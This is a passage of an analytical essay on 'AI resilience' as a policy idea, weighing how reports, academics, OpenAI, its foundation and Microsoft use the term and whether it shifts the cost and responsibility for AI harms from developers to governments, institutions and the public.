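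They applied the framework to Australia, using public data about its readiness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Without a baseline, they could not say whether the country was resilient enough, and they did not attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can make a country look better prepared than it is. Australia ranked second in the world on one index's measure of responsible biological research, although it scored only 50 per cent and had no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale. Another index placed it in the top tier for cybersecurity, but in 2024 only 15 per cent of government entities met the required security practices. Under citizen preparedness, they recorded full marks for risk communication, which does not show whether people have the means to prepare, and pointed to a separate survey of householders.

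The improvements they identified were mostly tasks for public bodies, such as stockpiling for health emergencies, screening purchases of dangerous materials and meeting existing cybersecurity rules. The framework does not specify who would pay for them, but Gandhi and colleagues want the affected communities to help decide which risks it covers.

### Untested measures and the question of cost

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They define a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, and adapt so that the next one does less harm. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can help resist a biological attack by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Health authorities can absorb the shock through contact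 tracing and quarantine, and recover with stockpiled vaccines. Governments can then adapt by strengthening international rules. For deceptive AI-generated media, the examples range from media literacy lessons to legal liability for people who spread such material without disclosing what it is. Resilience in this sense covers some prevention, because "resist" includes stopping an attack before it happens, and the examples include some upstream measures, such as independent audits of AI systems before deployment.

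They found that current efforts are uneven and largely untested. Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyber incidents, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Most of the examples come from dangers that did not involve AI, and there is little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against AI. Success in one place may also depend on preparations elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work.

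For these reasons Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a layer of protection alongside safeguards on the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, also argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern advanced AI, not replace them.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks from their models and have limited incentives to pay for defences that benefit everyone. Known funding for such defences is small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this will support. Governments could make developers bear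 more of the cost of harm through liability rules, or pay for more of the defences themselves through tax credits and public purchasing. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave open how much of the burden governments should carry.

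## Companies adopt the language of resilience and the objection reaches AI, 2026

In 2026 AI companies adopted the word resilience. OpenAI listed it among its core principles, and its foundation began to fund it. Two academics who had long recommended resilience argued that it requires nothing of AI companies. In August a group of researchers published the critics' objection to AI resilience, but gave it only one sentence.

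### A policy that costs AI companies nothing

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unforeseen dangers could justify extraordinary government action, such as keeping some products off the market. They called an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal processes of government. They wrote that resilience requires no such intervention and "does not impose costs on AI companies". But it requires legislation, public money, cooperation between agencies and early warning systems, and they doubted that the US federal government was good at providing these. They conceded that restrictions are "morally satisfying", because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risks.

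The sentence about costs overstates their position. Their main precedent is the spread of internet worms, which people fought with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster patches. Much of that work fell to the companies whose software was vulnerable. In *AI as Normal Technology* the same two authors favoured taxes on AI companies, and in the new essay they count audits and transparency requirements among the measures that both sides support. All of these place burdens on AI companies, though resilience does spare them limits on what they may release.

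Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger point is that such a limit burdens a tool's maker for a crime someone else commits. But several parties can share responsibility for one harm. By the criteria Krüger took from Young, a company that profits from a model and can change it bears some of the responsibility, even when a criminal bears more.

### The lesson of fire

The OpenAI Foundation described its own programme in June. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had moved from research to the foundation in March to run the programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalled that OpenAI's early staff expected a good outcome to depend mainly on alignment, the technical work of making models do what people intend. He now considers alignment only one part of the task. Zaremba named four areas for the foundation's initial work: preventing engineered pandemics, securing critical computer systems,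 making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

Zaremba cites fire and electricity as precedents. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying power in Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a National Electrical Code followed, and even children can now use a light switch safely.

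He was blunter in an interview, saying that "there is no way to align fire" and that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, took the word resilience to imply that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something to withstand. Zaremba's remark resembles the attitude that Evans and Reid attacked, in which danger is permanent and people can only adapt to it. It also describes AI poorly, because nobody designed fire, whereas OpenAI decides how to train its models and when to release them, and Zaremba's own programme pays for work on making models safer. His argument was stronger on jobs, since even the safest model could put people out of work.

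His precedents also support more regulation than his remark suggests. Building and electrical codes bind the people who build and wire houses. A householder does not need to understand electricity, because the electrician had to fit a breaker. If AI were regulated the same way, many of the duties would fall on developers and on the companies that build products from their models.

OpenAI has moved towards accepting such duties. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the company's head of global affairs proposed that developers agree to voluntary testing in exchange for liability protection from state AI laws. OpenAI (2026), in a policy agenda published in June, supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that hold developers accountable for failing to meet their safety responsibilities. It also wanted a comprehensive federal framework that would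 override state laws on the same risks. By September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting, for the few laboratories that develop the most capable models. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not supported before.

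OpenAI is therefore not using resilience to argue against all regulation. But Lehane's proposals are about preventing and disclosing failures. He wants companies to notify organisations whose systems a model has broken into, and does not mention compensating them.

### The objection in print

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warned that resilience could become an empty buzzword. They noted that technology companies use the word to promote their philanthropy and to support their stances against regulation. They wrote that one could object that this usage reinforces the idea that the technology is inevitable and passes responsibility to people downstream, who must then "adjust". They cited Chandler's 2014 book nearby as an example of how policy scholars have used the word, but did not credit the objection to him. Very little published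 work raises this objection to AI resilience by name.

They answer by using resilience in its social-scientific sense, which covers changing who has access to resources as well as coping with shocks. Companies can still use the word more loosely, however. Simons and colleagues also think AI governance is too complex for technical experts to solve from the centre, a premise that critics of resilience distrust. Much like Hayek, they favour decentralised action by people with better local information. Yet, like the central bankers after 2008, they argue from the limits of prediction to regulation, suggesting that governments could make protective measures compulsory for companies.

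Other writers have made parts of the objection in different ways. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticise companies for leaving users to manage the faults of AI. Their examples include ChatGPT's notice to check important information and Character.ai's reminder that the chatbot is not a real person. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, blame neoliberal ideology for the assumption that citizens are rational and self-sufficient. Data protection law, for instance, lets companies use the data of people who consent, although AI systems are so complex that meaningful consent is nearly impossible.

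Several experts came closer still in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), a report from Elon University. The centre invited more than 4,000 experts, of whom 386 answered at least one question and 249 responded in writing to an open question. In its summary, the centre reported that the experts urged an "institutions-first" agenda because individual grit would not be enough. This is the centre's reading of the essays, since none of the published poll questions covered the point, and its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* describes the exercise as non-scientific. The reading is still plausible, because many of the experts answered with laws, audits and regulators even though the open question was largely about capacities to cultivate and coping strategies to teach.

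Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer in London, gave the version of the objection closest to the original critique. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, he described people learning to phrase their appeals in ways that suit an algorithm. He called this coping rather than resilience, which he said requires the ability to question a system and refuse its unjust outcomes. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* quotes Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation, on a dangerous kind of resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender". Other contributors disagreed, including David Vivancos, who runs a technology company in Madrid. He wrote that resisting AI offers only an illusion of choice and urged people to engage with it instead.

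### What Microsoft leaves to its customers

Simons and colleagues devoted most of their paper to a method for checking what a company contributes to resilience. They reversed Gandhi and colleagues' framework for assessing countries and asked how a company's decisions affect the society around it. They studied AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, and chose Microsoft as their example.

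They defined 16 indicators, most of them drawn from expert recommendations published at the University of California, Berkeley. One indicator covers ways to halt an agent, and another covers repairing or compensating for the harm it causes. The team searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 excerpts to the indicators.

The documents were strongest on safety measures that Microsoft also sells, such as security software and tools that give each agent a verifiable identity. They were weaker on commitments that could conflict with its commercial interests, including fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdown, public incident reports and redress for people harmed. "Remediation" generally meant fixing a security problem, not compensating anyone. Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to provide human oversight and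 access controls. Simons and colleagues concluded that Microsoft's guidance on use shifts responsibility for safe deployment to customers, when the company could have made the products safe by default. Meanwhile, Microsoft was encouraging customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers".

This is evidence of responsibilisation, but many of the customers are large organisations. A bank has staff who can supervise an agent, and it may know better than Microsoft which payments need a human signature. A small school that buys the same software may have nobody to supervise the agent. People harmed by a customer's agent may be in the worst position, because they did not choose the software and the study found no firm commitment to compensate them.

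The study covers only Microsoft, which the researchers chose partly because it publishes so much. They read only public documents, so Microsoft may have safeguards it does not describe, or may describe some it has not put into practice. They did not test whether independent coders would assign the excerpts to the same indicators, and left that to future work. They write in their summary that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their own table lists a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions while an agent is running.

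### Defences for hospitals, networks and laboratories

None of these authors tests the resilience agendas against the full critique. The critique suggests four questions about each agenda. Does it treat the harm as unavoidable? Who has to act, and who pays? Do developers keep their duties and liability? Can the people affected change or refuse the course of AI development?

The charge of fatalism is mostly wrong for public-health and cyber defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think dangerous capabilities will inevitably spread, but not that attacks must succeed. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching a hospital's software can each stop an attack or limit the disruption from one.

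The charge has more force against the claim that capabilities will spread whatever anyone does. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, with good reason, that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. If one developer trains its newest model to refuse a dangerous request, an attacker can wait and download another company's model, and no single developer can prevent that. But open-weight models exist because companies decide to release them, and some of the people who expect them to spread also oppose restricting them. Lehane, for example, predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier, and also argues that safety law should not become an indirect policy on open weights. Defenders benefit from open models too, so leaving them unrestricted may be the right policy. But it is still a choice, and the public can reasonably ask those who profit from it to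 help pay for the defences.

Institutions would carry out nearly all of these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that cannot yet defend themselves. One of the California bills that Lehane endorsed would require gene-synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Neither measure requires householders to do anything, so Joseph's objection about individual responsibility does not apply. However, taxpayers and gene-synthesis companies would pay more of the cost than AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. If the public money never arrives, hospitals will have to deal with the new danger within their existing budgets.

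Lehane wants both better defences and lighter duties for developers, but the first does not require the second. The danger is that governments will treat better defences as a substitute for developers' duties, which Gandhi and colleagues' framework already allows to some extent. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a durable strategy for a world of AI risk as "less about how models are developed and more about how they are deployed". A government that followed this advice too closely could neglect the developers.

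These defences give the public no new power over what developers build. Voters can influence how much a government spends on them, but they need other laws to stop a model's release.

### AI literacy and learning through use

The critique fits AI literacy better, because the public has to do much of the adapting. OpenAI's June agenda included education, AI literacy and workforce training in AI resilience. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) argue that human resilience is a core capability for the age of AI because many institutions are adapting too slowly. They also want groups and organisations to become more resilient, but they begin with a person's ability to stay goal-directed under stress. They say that general resilience can be trained, but that causal evidence specific to AI is still emerging.

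OpenAI also treats public use as part of how AI becomes safe. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company held back its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, at a time when it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden step. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and wants to learn from each how to make the next one safe. This policy comes close to the praise of exposure to danger that Evans and Reid criticised, except that OpenAI expects to improve its product as a result, though users still encounter the faults before the company has fixed them.

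OpenAI wants public investment in AI literacy, teacher training, broadband and access to AI tools. Some of that money could go to AI companies, which would gain both sales and customers trained to use their products. A literacy programme can still be worth paying for, but governments should be wary of letting the companies design it.

Maitra and colleagues fear that a focus on individual behaviour will also weaken the demand for regulation. They cite studies of climate debates in which talk of personal responsibility crowded out talk of systemic change, because public attention is limited. Evans and Reid's argument depends on such an effect, so the evidence helps their case, although it comes from climate policy. In its agenda, OpenAI supports AI literacy alongside enforceable rules, independent audits and age checks to protect teenagers, which suggests that individual responsibility and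 regulation can be promoted together. It also supports parental controls, which leave some of the responsibility to parents.

The best defence of AI literacy is that people are safer if they know about fraudulent phone calls in cloned voices, because regulators will never stop them all. Knowledge can also help people to object. Barrio wants education to cover how to question and challenge AI as well as how to work with it. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business planning tool in a small business centre, defines resilience as a community's capacity to "adopt, adapt, and refuse AI". The critique has little force against literacy that helps people challenge or refuse AI, but it applies fully to a course that only teaches them to use the tools.

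Even a good course does not give anyone the power to refuse. OpenAI says that educators should set the pace at which schools adopt AI, which would give teachers some control. Antoine Vergne, who organises public participation in decision-making, asked for much more in the same collection as Barrio. He called for institutions in which citizens make binding decisions about where AI is deployed. Without a right of this kind, a worker can understand why an automated system rejected an application and still be unable to contest it.

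### Grants from companies

Grants can meet one of the critics' strongest demands, that people given a new responsibility also be given the means to carry it out. Zaremba points out that large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, and expects the foundation to devote significant resources to those that cannot. If a grant pays for a security engineer at a rural hospital, the hospital gains protection it could not otherwise afford, which is better than receiving a list of recommended precautions.

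But the hospital has no right to the money, and the foundation can decide not to renew it. Zaremba also does not say how much of the foundation's promised $25 billion will go to AI resilience, or when. A tax on AI companies would provide steadier income and leave elected governments to decide how to spend it.

The donor also decides which dangers its funding covers. The foundation has a separate programme for jobs, to which it has committed $250 million, according to Heath. But Zaremba's four areas do not include the concentration of power in AI companies, although OpenAI names resisting such concentration as one of its principles. Zaremba says the foundation will expand into other areas, so the gap may close, but for now it resembles the omissions from the British table of risks in 2011.

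Some of the grant money is for model safety, so the grants do not treat all harm as unavoidable. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, and their findings could give the public grounds to demand changes from OpenAI itself. But a grant cannot oblige a developer to act on those findings, or make it liable if its model helps someone break into the hospital anyway. In Zaremba's history of fire, cities needed building codes as well as hydrants. A foundation can pay for the equivalent of hydrants, but only governments can impose binding codes on AI developers.
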